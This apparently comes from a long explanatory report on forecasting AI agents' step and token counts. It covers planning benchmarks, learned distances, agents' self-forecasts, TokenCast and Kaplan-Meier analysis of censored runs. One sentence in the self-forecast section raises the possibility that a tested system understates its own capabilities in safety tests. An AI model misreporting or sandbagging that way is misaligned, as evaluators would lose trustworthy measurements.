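An evaluator who has measured Claude Opus 4.6 in BabyAI could expect it to solve about three quarters of new 18-step tasks there, but would be wrong to expect the same success rate on 18-step tasks in other environments.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compares nine models from 2024 and early 2025 with Fast Downward, a widely used planner, on the same tasks. The models are old, but the comparison between domains is still useful.

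| Domain | Average length of the planner's plans | Success of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 10.4 | 100% |
| Blocks | 26.9 | 100% |
| Tidybot (household robot) | 39.5 | 5.3% |
| Satellite | 40.0 | 85.0% |
| Barman (robot bartender) | 98.7 | 28.6% |

The planner produced plans of almost equal length for Satellite and Tidybot, yet the best model solved 17 of 20 Satellite tasks and one of 19 Tidybot tasks. The Barman tasks also had a higher success rate than Tidybot, although their plans were more than twice as long. In Tidybot, the robot has a limited reach and objects block each other, so the model has to keep track of many positions at once. Goebel and Zips suspect that the models did well in some domains because they had seen similar problems in training, which plan length doesn't measure.

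The planner's plans are also not the shortest possible. GPT-o3 mini solved all 20 blocks tasks in an average of 18.5 steps, so the average minimum is at most 18.5, and the planner's plans were on average at least 45% longer than necessary. An evaluator who treated the planner's plan lengths as minimums would wrongly conclude that the model had used fewer steps than the tasks require.

The puzzles used by Debnath and colleagues show the same kind of gap. They tried four open-weight models on 40 tasks from each test domain. None solved any Logistics tasks, but three of the four solved 30% to 40% of the Blocksworld tasks. Among the instances with a known n*, the median n* is 5 in Logistics and 4 in Blocksworld, a difference far too small to explain the result.

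In these comparisons, the domains differ in many ways besides their names. Debnath and colleagues isolated the effect of names by changing nothing else. They took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced some or all of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones. The possible moves, n* and every relaxed estimate stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B then had to write a plan for each version:

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved | 95% confidence interval |
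|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model never refused to answer. It made more mistakes, such as inventing actions or using them when their preconditions didn't hold.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks, and the intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly. In the separate test of four models, the same Qwen model solved only 30% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The samples may have differed in difficulty, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on the exact drop of 27.5 points. Debnath and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may handle strange names better.

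The idea of renaming goes back to *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), an early planning benchmark for language models. *PlanBench* included versions of Blocksworld and Logistics with misleading or random names, which an ordinary planner would treat as identical to the originals. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks (34.3%) with the normal names.

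Real computer tasks vary in the same way. The shortest repair for a web server may be two commands whether the server runs well-known software or an in-house program with no public documentation. But a language model would probably need many more steps for the in-house program than for the well-known software.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible reason why no single number can rank tasks for every model. They used 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as which actions are possible now, what an action changes, and whether a fact can ever become true. They then compared statistical models of who answers which questions correctly. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two separate abilities:

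p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the AI model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If one term is 90% and the other is 20%, p is 18%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues interpret one ability as working out the local effects of actions and the other as working out what is reachable anywhere in the task. Larger models were much better than smaller ones at the first but hardly better at the second. All the models were open-weight, with at most 27 billion parameters, so this pattern may not hold for frontier models.

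For 981 questions, difficulty could be compared with the plan length of the underlying problem. The correlation was +0.11 for local effects and −0.28 for reachability, so questions from problems with longer plans were slightly easier on reachability. Plan length is therefore a weak measure of difficulty for the separate skills that planning requires. This doesn't contradict the results from BabyAI, because whether an action is possible now has little to do with how far away the goal is.

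### How many steps successful agents take

To set a budget or judge how soon harm could occur, an evaluator needs to know how T compares with n* in successful runs, as well as whether the agent succeeds.

When a model writes the whole plan at once, the number of actions it uses is often close to the solver's plan length. Malek and colleagues measured efficiency as the solver's plan length divided by the number of actions the model used, counting only successful plans. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.955, so it would typically use about 21 actions where the solver used 20. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.907, GPT-5.4 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.781. Qwen 2.5-72B averaged 0.443, which means its plans were typically more than twice as long as the solver's, though few of them succeeded. For the Claude models and Kimi-K2.5, efficiency varied by no more than four percentage points between grid sizes, even though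 the solver's average plan grew from 6.6 actions on the smallest grids to 24.4 on the largest.

For these models, the solver's plan length predicts T very well when the plan works. However, the average excludes the tasks the models failed, which probably include many that required a detour. The L-shaped routes are either nearly optimal or blocked, so few plans are long but still work.

Kang found a similar pattern in workflows. On solvable problems, 85% of Llama 3.1-405B's plans were valid and 69% were also as short as possible, so about four in five of its valid plans had exactly n* steps. Less than 1% of all the models' plans had more than ten steps. The longest, by Llama 3.1-8B, had 32 steps, although no problem in the set needed more than eight.

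The number of extra steps may depend on something other than plan length. For every model given the longer of Kang's two prompts, the degree to which actions depended on each other's results explained a significant part of the variation in whether plans were optimal. An evaluator who multiplied n* by a fixed factor would not account for this dependence.

A plan can also contain extra steps that do no harm. In an example from PlanBench, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: lift the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and place it on the red one. GPT-4 first took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table. Its plan worked but took six actions, 1.5 times the minimum.

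An agent that acts step by step has more reasons to take extra steps than one that writes out a full plan first. A wrong move often makes a written plan fail, but an acting agent can see the result, correct it, and still reach the goal in more steps. It also needs steps to find out information that a written puzzle states in full.

The audit of terminal tasks by Huang, Hua and colleagues gives an idea of how much this adds. The table shows the median number of turns without a cap and the median smallest cap that still allowed a pass.

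| Task set | Turns without a cap | Smallest passing cap | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4 |
| RST | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8 | 1 | 8.0 | 7 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 9 | 1 | 9.0 | 8 |
| The auditors' own tasks | 45 | 40 | 1.1 | 5 |

The ratios range from 1.1 to 9, but the differences range only from 4 to 8. This would make sense if the agent spent a few turns looking around at the start and checking its work at the end, however long the task was. In that case, adding a constant to the minimum would predict T better than multiplying it.

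This is only a hint, because the figures are medians for whole sets of tasks and one model took all the uncapped turns. The caps also jumped from 20 to 40, so the difference in the last row could be anywhere from 5 to 24. An evaluator with step counts for individual tasks could easily compare the two formulas.

Even if the overhead were constant, n* wouldn't be useful for every set of tasks. Three of the five sets have a median cap of one turn, yet the model took a median of 5, 8 and 9 turns on them. When the minimum is this small, almost all of T comes from the agent's habits and what it has to discover. The minimum matters much more for long tasks, where necessary work takes up most of the run.

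### From a relaxed estimate to the agent's steps

It is tempting to join these results together: a relaxed estimate tracks n*, n* tracks T, so the estimate must track T. Correlations don't work this way unless they are high. Suppose the estimate has a rank correlation of a with n*, and n* has a rank correlation of b with T on the same tasks. The correlation between the estimate and T can then be anywhere from

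ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.93, as for h-add, and b = 0.6, the correlation can be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.85. With b = 0.3, it can be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.63, so the estimate might not help at all. The correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if b is above about 0.37.

The planning studies above don't give a value of b for agents that use tools, because their models wrote plans or answered questions instead of acting one step at a time.

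BabyAI would be convenient for a direct test. According to Malek and colleagues, the BALROG benchmark already has language models act in BabyAI one step at a time, with only a partial view of the grid. Since BabyAI has a small, fixed set of actions, an evaluator could write a symbolic model of each level and compute a relaxed estimate of plan length from its starting state. The evaluator would then run the agent several times on each level and check whether levels with higher estimates had higher median step counts. Failed runs would have to rank as longer than any successful run, because leaving them out would remove the hardest levels from the comparison.

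Such a test should also include a trivial predictor, such as the number of unmet goals, because counting goals ranked the Logistics puzzles as well as h-add did. It should report results for each domain separately. If one domain has short, easy tasks and another has long, hard ones, pooling them could give a high correlation even if the estimate couldn't rank the tasks within either domain.

Results from the agent itself may be worth more than a better estimate of n*. Debnath and colleagues used several scores to decide which puzzles to give to Qwen and which to a symbolic planner. When they set the cut-off without any results from Qwen, routing by ARC's score solved 73% of the Blocksworld puzzles, 50% of the Logistics puzzles and 65% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles. After they adjusted the cut-off using 140 of Qwen's results in each domain, it solved 99% to 100%. ARC had been the worst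 estimate in the earlier table, yet it did better here than counting objects or goals. (They didn't try h-add.)

These percentages overstate the method's benefit, because the planner solved every puzzle it received and would have scored 100% if sent all of them. Part of the improvement may come from learning not to use Qwen, especially on Logistics, where it almost never succeeded. But evaluators want to know when an agent is likely to fail, and they can't learn that from n*. A practical compromise is to run the agent on a few tasks with low, medium and high estimates, and to use the estimate for the remaining tasks of that kind only if T rises with it.

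## Forecasts made by trained models and by the agents themselves

An evaluator who has recorded runs of an agent can train a model on them to predict step counts instead of relying on plan lengths. With a language model agent, the evaluator can also ask it how much work a task will take. Neither method needs a symbolic model, so both work in a shell or a web browser, where nobody can list every possible action.

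However, such forecasts may predict the wrong quantity. T counts the agent's steps until it succeeds, but real runs also end when the agent gives up, submits a wrong answer or reaches a limit. A model trained on all these runs learns to predict when a run will stop, whatever the reason.

### Learning distances from experience

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal along with the current state, so one network can learn to reach many goals. Many goal-conditioned methods also learn a distance d(s, g), the number of steps from state s to goal g.

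A trained model's forecast of the steps to a goal can mean either the minimum step count, n*, or the average T under one particular policy. Suppose a robot exploring a building often walks from the lobby to the laboratory. One corridor takes 4 steps and another takes 20, and the robot uses the short one a quarter of the time. The minimum is 4, while the average under the policy that gathered the data is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 20 = 16. A better policy trained on the same data would need fewer steps.

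A network can learn the expected number of steps between two states by training on pairs of states from the same run and predicting how many steps separated them. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues used this method in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2020). Because each pair comes from a run that reached the second state, the network estimates the expected number of steps given that the agent gets there. If half of a robot's walks from the lobby never reach the laboratory, those walks are left out of the average.

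The shortest distance satisfies an equation:

d(s, g) = 1 + min d(s′, g), with d(g, g) = 0,

where the minimum covers every state s′ that one action can reach from s. Training adjusts the network until the two sides roughly agree. This lets it combine parts of different runs. If one run went from A to B in three steps and another went from B to C in two, the network can learn that C is at most five steps from A, although no run went all the way.

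The network's errors can go either way, so the result is not a reliable lower bound. Taking the minimum favours states whose distance the network underestimates, and each estimate depends on the next, so errors build up over long distances. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many methods still performed far below the maximum on long tasks, and the experiments suggested that task length was the main cause.

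Learning distances to many goals goes back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) added a way to learn from failed runs by treating a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. This is attractive for tasks that an agent almost never completes. But if no run has come near the real goal, the network has to extrapolate the distance from what it learned about other goals.

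The number of steps between two states also depends on direction. Deleting a configuration file takes one command, while recreating it may take dozens. A network that represents states as points and measures the ordinary distance between them gives the same estimate both ways, so it must be wrong in at least one direction. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Tongzhou Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses networks whose distances can differ by direction but still obey the triangle inequality, so a route from s to g through w is never shorter than the distance from s to g.

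Learned distances work best when an agent returns to similar states many times, as a robot does in one building. A language model agent's state includes the files on the machine and the conversation so far, and its next task may be on a machine it has never used. An evaluator would probably need many runs on closely related tasks to learn a useful distance.

### Reading steps off a discounted value

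Many reinforcement learning systems learn a value rather than a distance. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and the reward shrinks by a factor γ, the discount, for every step it takes. The value is then the average of γ^T. If T is the same in every run, an evaluator can recover it exactly:

T = ln V / ln γ.

The formula underestimates the mean number of steps when T varies. If an agent is equally likely to succeed after 10 steps or 100, and γ is 0.95, a 10-step run earns 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 and a 100-step run earns 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, so V ≈ 0.302. The formula converts this to about 23 steps, but the mean is 55. The estimate is too low because the 100-step runs contribute only about 1% of V, even though they make up half of all runs.

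Even with an exact value, the implied count cannot exceed the mean. A discount closer to 1 reduces the bias. For example, the same agent appears to need 45 steps at γ = 0.99 and 54 at γ = 0.999. However, it usually makes training harder, because the network has to account for rewards much further in the future.

The value also doesn't show how often an agent fails. Suppose a second agent succeeds after 10 steps in half of its runs and never succeeds in the others. At γ = 0.95 its value is 0.299, which again implies about 23 steps. This is almost equal to the first agent's value, even though the first agent always succeeds within 100 steps and the second succeeds in only half of its runs, however many steps it is allowed.

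A reward of −1 per step with no discount avoids the bias, since the value is then −55 for the first agent, but it is minus infinity for the second. A network can handle both cases if it outputs a probability for each range of step counts, with a last category for "more than 100 steps or never". These probabilities forecast the success curve, and an evaluator can read a budget from them.

### Training on shortest plans

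Planning researchers have also trained networks to predict n*. In *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks*, Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2019) aimed for one network that would work in domains it had never been trained on. Their method still needs a symbolic model, but it replaces formulas such as h-add with a heuristic learned from examples.

In a hypergraph, a single link can join any number of points. Here each point is a fact, and each link is an action that joins its preconditions to the facts it adds. The neural network is given only whether each fact is true now, whether the goal requires it, what each action costs, and how many preconditions and added facts each action has. In each of ten rounds, every fact passes information along the links to its neighbours. The network then combines the results by addition and outputs a single estimate of the number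 of steps left. It was trained on small tasks that a planner had solved optimally, and it learned to match the true number of steps left from each state along the solution.

This hypergraph describes the delete relaxation, so it leaves out what actions delete. Training on real plans can partly make up for that, because the network may learn that tasks of a certain shape need more steps than the relaxation implies. But the network must give the same estimate to two tasks that differ only in their deletions, because their hypergraphs are identical. For the truck with ten packages, n* is 40 if loading deletes the fact "truck empty" and 22 if it doesn't.

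Shen and colleagues used very small training sets. For Gripper, they trained on three tasks, with one, two and three balls respectively, and tested on tasks with 4 to 20 balls. They also trained one network on Blocksworld, Gripper and Zenotravel (planes carrying passengers) and used its estimates to guide A* search. With five minutes per task, the search solved 97% of new Blocksworld tasks with six to ten blocks, the same share as with the LM-cut heuristic.

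In a transfer test, a network trained only on Gripper and Zenotravel solved 88% of an easier set of Blocksworld tasks with four to eight blocks. Its search explored fewer states than search with h-max, but h-max, h-add and LM-cut all solved every task. The network transferred less well in the other two combinations. On Gripper, it matched the established lower bounds on smaller tasks but could not handle large ones, and on Zenotravel it did better than h-max but worse than LM-cut and h-add.

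These experiments measure how well the estimate guides a search, including the time needed to compute the estimate, rather than how close it is to n*. An evaluator who wants a step count would have to check the error separately, and the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. For a domain with a complete symbolic model, the evaluator can instead compute LM-cut, which needs no training and is a lower bound.

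The same kind of network could learn T instead of n* if it were trained on examples from an agent's runs. It would then predict that agent's behaviour, and the evaluator would have to collect the runs first.

### Asking the agent before it starts

A language model can estimate quantities it was not trained to estimate, as Debnath and colleagues found when Qwen ranked puzzles by plan length. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their own future effort. The researchers tested eight models from 2025 on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and recorded four full runs per model on each task.

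For the forecast, the same agent received the same task and tools, but with instructions to estimate how many input and output tokens a complete repair would take instead of making the repair. It could read files and run the existing tests before giving its estimate, which it had to divide into phases such as reading, debugging and checking. The prompt included one worked example. Each model made three forecasts per task.

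The highest Pearson correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For input tokens, which make up most of the total, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and its square is the share of the variation that the line explains, which is about 15% for a correlation of 0.39. Such a forecast can help identify a group of tasks that use many tokens on average, but it is a poor guide to how many any one task will use.

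Every model also forecast too few tokens, especially input tokens. Bai and colleagues thought the worked example might have anchored the forecasts, so they removed it for the two models that still followed the instructions without it. The underestimates became worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Part of this bias probably comes from how input tokens accumulate. In the server example, doubling the number of turns more than tripled the input tokens, so an agent that expected half the turns it took would forecast less than a third of the input tokens. The prompt asked the agents to consider the number of tool calls when making their forecast, but didn't ask them to report it. An evaluator who needs a step count could ask for that number, which should be easier to predict than input tokens.

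Another part of the bias may come from the scoring. The prompt asked how many tokens the agent would need to complete the task successfully, but Bai and colleagues compared the forecasts with token use on all 500 tasks, including those the agent failed. Failed runs tend to be long. On the 100 tasks that no model solved, Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved, and the GPT-5 models used up to half a million more. An agent that correctly forecast the tokens needed for a successful repair would therefore seem too optimistic if it then used two million tokens and failed.

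Runs also vary for no visible reason. The most expensive of the four runs on a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the difference could reach a factor of 30. No forecast made before the run can predict this part. Let B be the variance between the tasks' true averages and W the variance between runs of the same task. If actual use is an average over four runs, the highest correlation any forecast can reach is

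√(B / (B + W/4)).

For this limit to be as low as 0.39, W would have to be about 22 times B. That seems unlikely, since average use differed by up to seven million tokens between tasks. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from weak forecasts rather than random variation in the runs.

Human judgement may have predicted token use as well as the agent did, but not much better. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates, in broad categories, of how long each repair would take a developer. These estimates had a rank correlation with token use of 0.32 by Kendall's measure. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the agent's Pearson correlation, because Kendall's measure usually gives lower values for the same relationship. Still, an evaluator who already has human time estimates may gain little by asking the agent.

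Asking an agent for a forecast can also use more tokens than running the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many on the forecast as on the repair, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

The method needs no training data, so an evaluator can use it immediately with a new agent or a new kind of task. The evaluator still has to check its accuracy each time, because accuracy varied considerably between models. Safety tests also pose a problem because the forecast comes from the system being tested, which may have been trained in ways that make it understate what it can do.

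### Updating the forecast during a run

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster that uses a run's log to revise its estimate after every call to the model. The forecaster consists of decision trees rather than a language model, and all its forecasts for one run take about 33 milliseconds of computing time. The training data came from 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks in software repair, web-style question answering, exam questions and long documents.

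The method rests on some bookkeeping that keeps track of rereading. TokenCast divides a run into segments and describes each by three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth of the input g, and a remainder b. If the segment starts with an input of L tokens, its total cost is

C = nL + b.

When segment B follows segment A, the combined remainder is

b = b_A + b_B + n_B · g_A.

The last term counts the tokens used to reread A's added text in every call of B. In the server run, the input starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 300 per turn, and each reply has 100 tokens. The first three turns (A) use 4,200 tokens, so n = 3, g = 900 and b = 1,200. The other five (B) start at 1,900 and use 13,000, so n = 5 and b = 3,500. The combined remainder is 1,200 + 3,500 + 5 × 900 = 9,200, and the whole run uses 8 × 1,000 + 9,200 = 17,200 tokens, which matches 4,200 + 13,000. Rereading the text from the first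 three turns uses more than a quarter of that total.

After each call, TokenCast predicts these numbers for the rest of the run. It also predicts the remaining total directly, and a final model combines the two predictions. The most useful predictors at this stage were the size of the last input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress.

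Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with other methods, including forecasts by the agents themselves. The simplest of these methods ignores the task and predicts the median token count of the same model's past runs. The table shows each method's average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens.

| Model | When | TokenCast | Agent's own forecast | Median of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
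| GPT-5.4 | Before the run | 144 | 152 | 179 |
| | After each call | 80 | 126 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before the run | 151 | 139 | 171 |
| | After each call | 89 | 122 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before the run | 158 | 164 | 193 |
| | After each call | 70 | 132 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Before the run | 213 | 195 | 232 |
| | After each call | 106 | 158 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Before the run | 192 | 221 | 284 |
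| | After each call | 124 | 173 | 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before the run | 272 | 265 | 302 |
| | After each call | 152 | 214 | 218 |

Before the run, neither TokenCast's forecasts nor the agents' own are much better than predicting the median. TokenCast's error is 8% to 32% lower than the median's, and the agents' error is 12% to 22% lower. GPT-5.4's typical run took 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the harness, so an error of 144,000 tokens is about half the length of the run.

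The errors after each call are smaller partly because fewer tokens remain to be predicted, so the median's errors shrink too. TokenCast now does 30% to 54% better than the median. The agents do only 2% to 13% better than the median, although they receive the record of the run so far, which they seem to use poorly.

The agents were also overconfident. They gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time. On tasks with many repeated runs, the ranges they gave before starting contained it 53% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82% of the time but were about twice as wide.

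TokenCast predicts how many more tokens an agent will use before its run stops. In the training data, a run ended when the agent submitted its work, gave a final answer or reached a cap of 500 calls, two hours or 30 million tokens. A forecast that only 20,000 tokens remain could therefore mean that the agent is about to succeed or about to submit a broken repair. GPT-5.4 solved 40.7% of its SWE-bench attempts with one of the two harnesses. Its success rate over all these tasks levels off near that figure as the budget grows. TokenCast would still forecast a finite number of tokens for every run, even though no budget raises the success rate to 80%.

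The same limit applies to the savings that Ouyang and colleagues report. They replayed recorded runs and stopped some early based on the forecasts. Stopping early used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, while the same share of runs reached their recorded end. That end could be a failure, so the replay doesn't show how many successful runs the policy would let finish. To estimate T, a forecaster would have to predict the chance of success as well as the length of the run.

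TokenCast did badly at first on new kinds of task. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on all but one domain of a separate collection of assistant tasks and tested it on the domain they had left out. Its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 1.47 times that of the agents' own forecasts, but this fell to 0.85 times when they added 20 tasks from the new domain to the training data. For a new agent, they report the error in predicting the cost of single calls. This was 1.02 times the error of using the median of the agent's past calls when TokenCast had no training data from that agent, and 0.95 times with 20 tasks. An evaluator should therefore expect to need full runs of about 20 tasks, and possibly more for a new agent, before a trained forecaster becomes more accurate than asking the agent.

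### The chance of finishing in the steps that remain

For a run in progress, the most direct question is how likely the agent is to succeed before it reaches the limit. If the run has lasted k steps without success and the budget is b, the answer is

P(T ≤ b | T > k) = (F(b) − F(k)) / (1 − F(k)),

where F is the success curve. In the ten invented server runs, nine succeeded within 60 steps, so the chance at the start is 90%. Five runs were still going after step 9, and four of these succeeded later, so the chance at that point is 80%. After step 24 it is 50%. These figures use only the number of steps taken. A forecaster that reads the log should do better than this, or there is no reason to use it.

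In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked six models almost exactly this question. Three were decision models, which return a choice or a probability instead of text, and three were general language models. Each model read a record of an agent's actions in ALFWorld or WebShop, a simulated online shop, and then had to give the probability that the agent would complete the task within the remaining steps if it took a certain action and continued with the same policy. Unlike TokenCast's forecasts, these estimates concern success, and the limit is measured in steps.

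Liu and colleagues wanted to find out which actions had helped, so they often gave the model the complete run, including what happened later, which means its answer was no longer a forecast. Given the full run, a decision model called JEV assigned an average score of 0.63 to actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. Liu and colleagues explain that every action in a run shares the same outcome, so a model given that outcome has little basis for scoring the actions differently. When they instead asked whether the action had made a useful contribution, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

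A real forecast can use only the part of the run that has already happened, and the evidence about forecasts made this way is indirect. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to act in ALFWorld and WebShop, adding JEV's scores to its usual reward. When the scores were success probabilities based only on the run so far, the model completed 79.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% when it was trained without the scores. In WebShop, success rose from 56.8% to 67.7%. The probabilities must therefore contain some useful information. But scores based on whether the action helped, also judged without seeing what came later, worked about equally well (78.3% and 66.6%), so the gain doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

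In one example, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but the agent put it there cold. JEV, shown only the run up to that action, scored the action 0.79 for whether it had helped. It scored the later trip to the microwave 0.23, although the task required it. If the same tendency affects JEV's success probabilities, they would be too high just after an agent has skipped a necessary step.

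Scoring every action in up to 19,200 training runs cost between $22 and $30, so an evaluator could afford to ask a decision model after every step how likely the agent is to succeed within 10, 20, 40 and 80 further steps. The answers would form a forecast of the success curve. Decision models need no training on the task, but Liu and colleagues tested them only on runs of at most 30 actions and left software engineering and other long tasks to future work.

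An evaluator would have to check the calibration of such probabilities before relying on them. Of the moments when the model predicted 70%, about 70% should come from runs that went on to succeed in time. This check requires runs with known outcomes, including enough successes. If an agent succeeds in 1% of its runs, a forecaster that always predicts 1% at the start is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which runs will succeed or how many steps they will take.

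## Measuring step counts with full runs and limited budgets

Checking any forecast requires full runs, and some of them will end without success. As in the server example, averaging only the successful runs makes the agent look better than it is. If the cap is 100 steps, a run that would have succeeded at step 150 is left out of the average.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on one task with a cap of 100 steps. Five runs succeed, after 20, 35, 35, 60 and 90 steps. One ends at step 50 because its host machine crashes, and the other four reach the cap. The successes average 48 steps, but only three of the ten runs had succeeded by step 48. Lowering the cap to 50 would make the agent look even faster, because the successes would then average 30 steps.

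### Censored runs and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

A run is censored if it ends before the evaluator can learn its outcome. In the example's five censored runs, the evaluator knows that T is more than 100 in four and more than 50 in the one that crashed. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses this partial information. Kaplan and Meier published it in 1958, and medical researchers use it for patients who leave a study early.

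The method looks at each step t where at least one run succeeds. If n runs are still going just before that step and d of them succeed at it, a share 1 − d/n goes on. Multiplying these shares together gives S(b), the estimated probability that a run has not succeeded by step b:

S(b) = product of (1 − d/n) over all such steps up to b.

The success curve is then F(b) = 1 − S(b).

| Step | Runs still going | Successes | Share that goes on | Not yet successful |
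|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 35 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 90 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 47% |

The runs still going at steps 20 and 35 include the crashed run, which has dropped out by step 60. The last column first falls below 50% at step 90, so the median is 90 steps, nearly twice the average for the successful runs. The curve ends at 53% success, so the evaluator can conclude only that 80% success would take more than 100 steps, if it can be reached at all.

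Kaplan-Meier makes little difference when only one run in ten crashes. Counting the crash as a failure gives a success rate of 50% at the cap, and leaving it out gives 56%. The method is more useful for pooling runs with different caps. Suppose 20 older runs had a cap of 50 steps, and five succeeded. Ten newer runs had a cap of 200, with three successes by step 50 and two later. The plain success rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. Kaplan-Meier gives 48% by step 200, because it doesn't count the 15 older runs that reached step 50 without succeeding as failures after that point.

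The estimate assumes that the runs that were cut off had the same prospects as those that continued. A power cut at the data centre meets this condition, but a crash that the agent caused by filling the disk does not and should count as an outcome of the run. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), which tests agents that build computer models of living tissue, similarly repeated runs that had failed because of the sandbox or the model provider but counted time-outs and invalid files as results.

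Repeating crashed runs biases the sample toward short successes if the crashes can happen at any time. With a 1% chance of a crash at every step, a run that needs 20 steps finishes 82% of the time and one that needs 90 steps finishes 40% of the time. Kaplan-Meier avoids this bias because it keeps the part of each run before the crash.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied the method to 84,540 agent runs. At each of 20 steps, numbered 0 to 19, an agent could claim a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. They timed when agents claimed the small reward, which happened in 17.6% of runs, and treated the other runs as censored at the end. Because agents held out in more than half of the runs, there is no Kaplan-Meier median for the runs as a whole. The restricted mean, which is the area under the curve up to the last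 step, was 16.47 steps. Evaluators who time success can also use the restricted mean when fewer than half of the runs succeed. In the ten-run example, the restricted mean is about 73 steps, which is the average length of an attempt with a cap of 100 steps and no crashes.

### When the agent gives up

When an agent gives up or submits a wrong final answer, statisticians call this a competing outcome, because it rules out the event of interest, reaching the goal. The run is not censored, since the evaluator knows how it ended and a larger budget would not have made it succeed.

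Treating runs that end in a wrong answer as censored can greatly inflate the estimated success rate. Suppose two of ten runs succeed at step 30, six submit a wrong answer at step 50, and the last two succeed at step 80. The agent succeeded in 40% of its runs. But if the six wrong answers are censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the success rate reaches 100% by step 80, because both runs that continued past step 50 succeeded.

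The correct calculation adds up the successes directly:

F(b) = sum of A · d/n over all steps up to b with a success.

Here A is the estimated share of runs still active just before the step, meaning they have neither succeeded nor given up. In the example, A is 1 at step 30 and 0.2 at step 80, so F(80) = 1 × 2/10 + 0.2 × 2/2 = 40%.

A monitor that stops runs because they look hopeless causes a related problem. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) points out that a fixed limit on steps or computing power usually meets the assumption behind censoring, but such a monitor breaks it. The runs it stops have worse prospects than those it lets continue, so Kaplan-Meier would overestimate success.

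They also work out how to score a forecaster on censored runs. Suppose that a forecaster gives a run an 80% chance of eventual success and the run then hits its limit. Scoring this as a failure gives ln 0.2 = −1.61 on the logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect. If 80% of runs in the same position would have succeeded with more time, the fair score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Finding that 80% requires continuing many runs from the same point, which takes a lot of compute. Raghu and colleagues therefore also offer the simple version, which counts every censored run as a failure. They warn that it rewards forecasting something different, the chance of succeeding before the limit. That forecast may be more useful to an evaluator who is setting a budget.

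### Are failed runs longer?

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, so length looks like a warning sign. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared the average lengths of failed and successful runs for three coding agents, counting thoughts, actions and results separately.

| Agent | Benchmark | Successful runs | Failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | SWE-bench Lite | 61 | 80 | 31.0% |
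| OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 158 | 178 | 12.6% |
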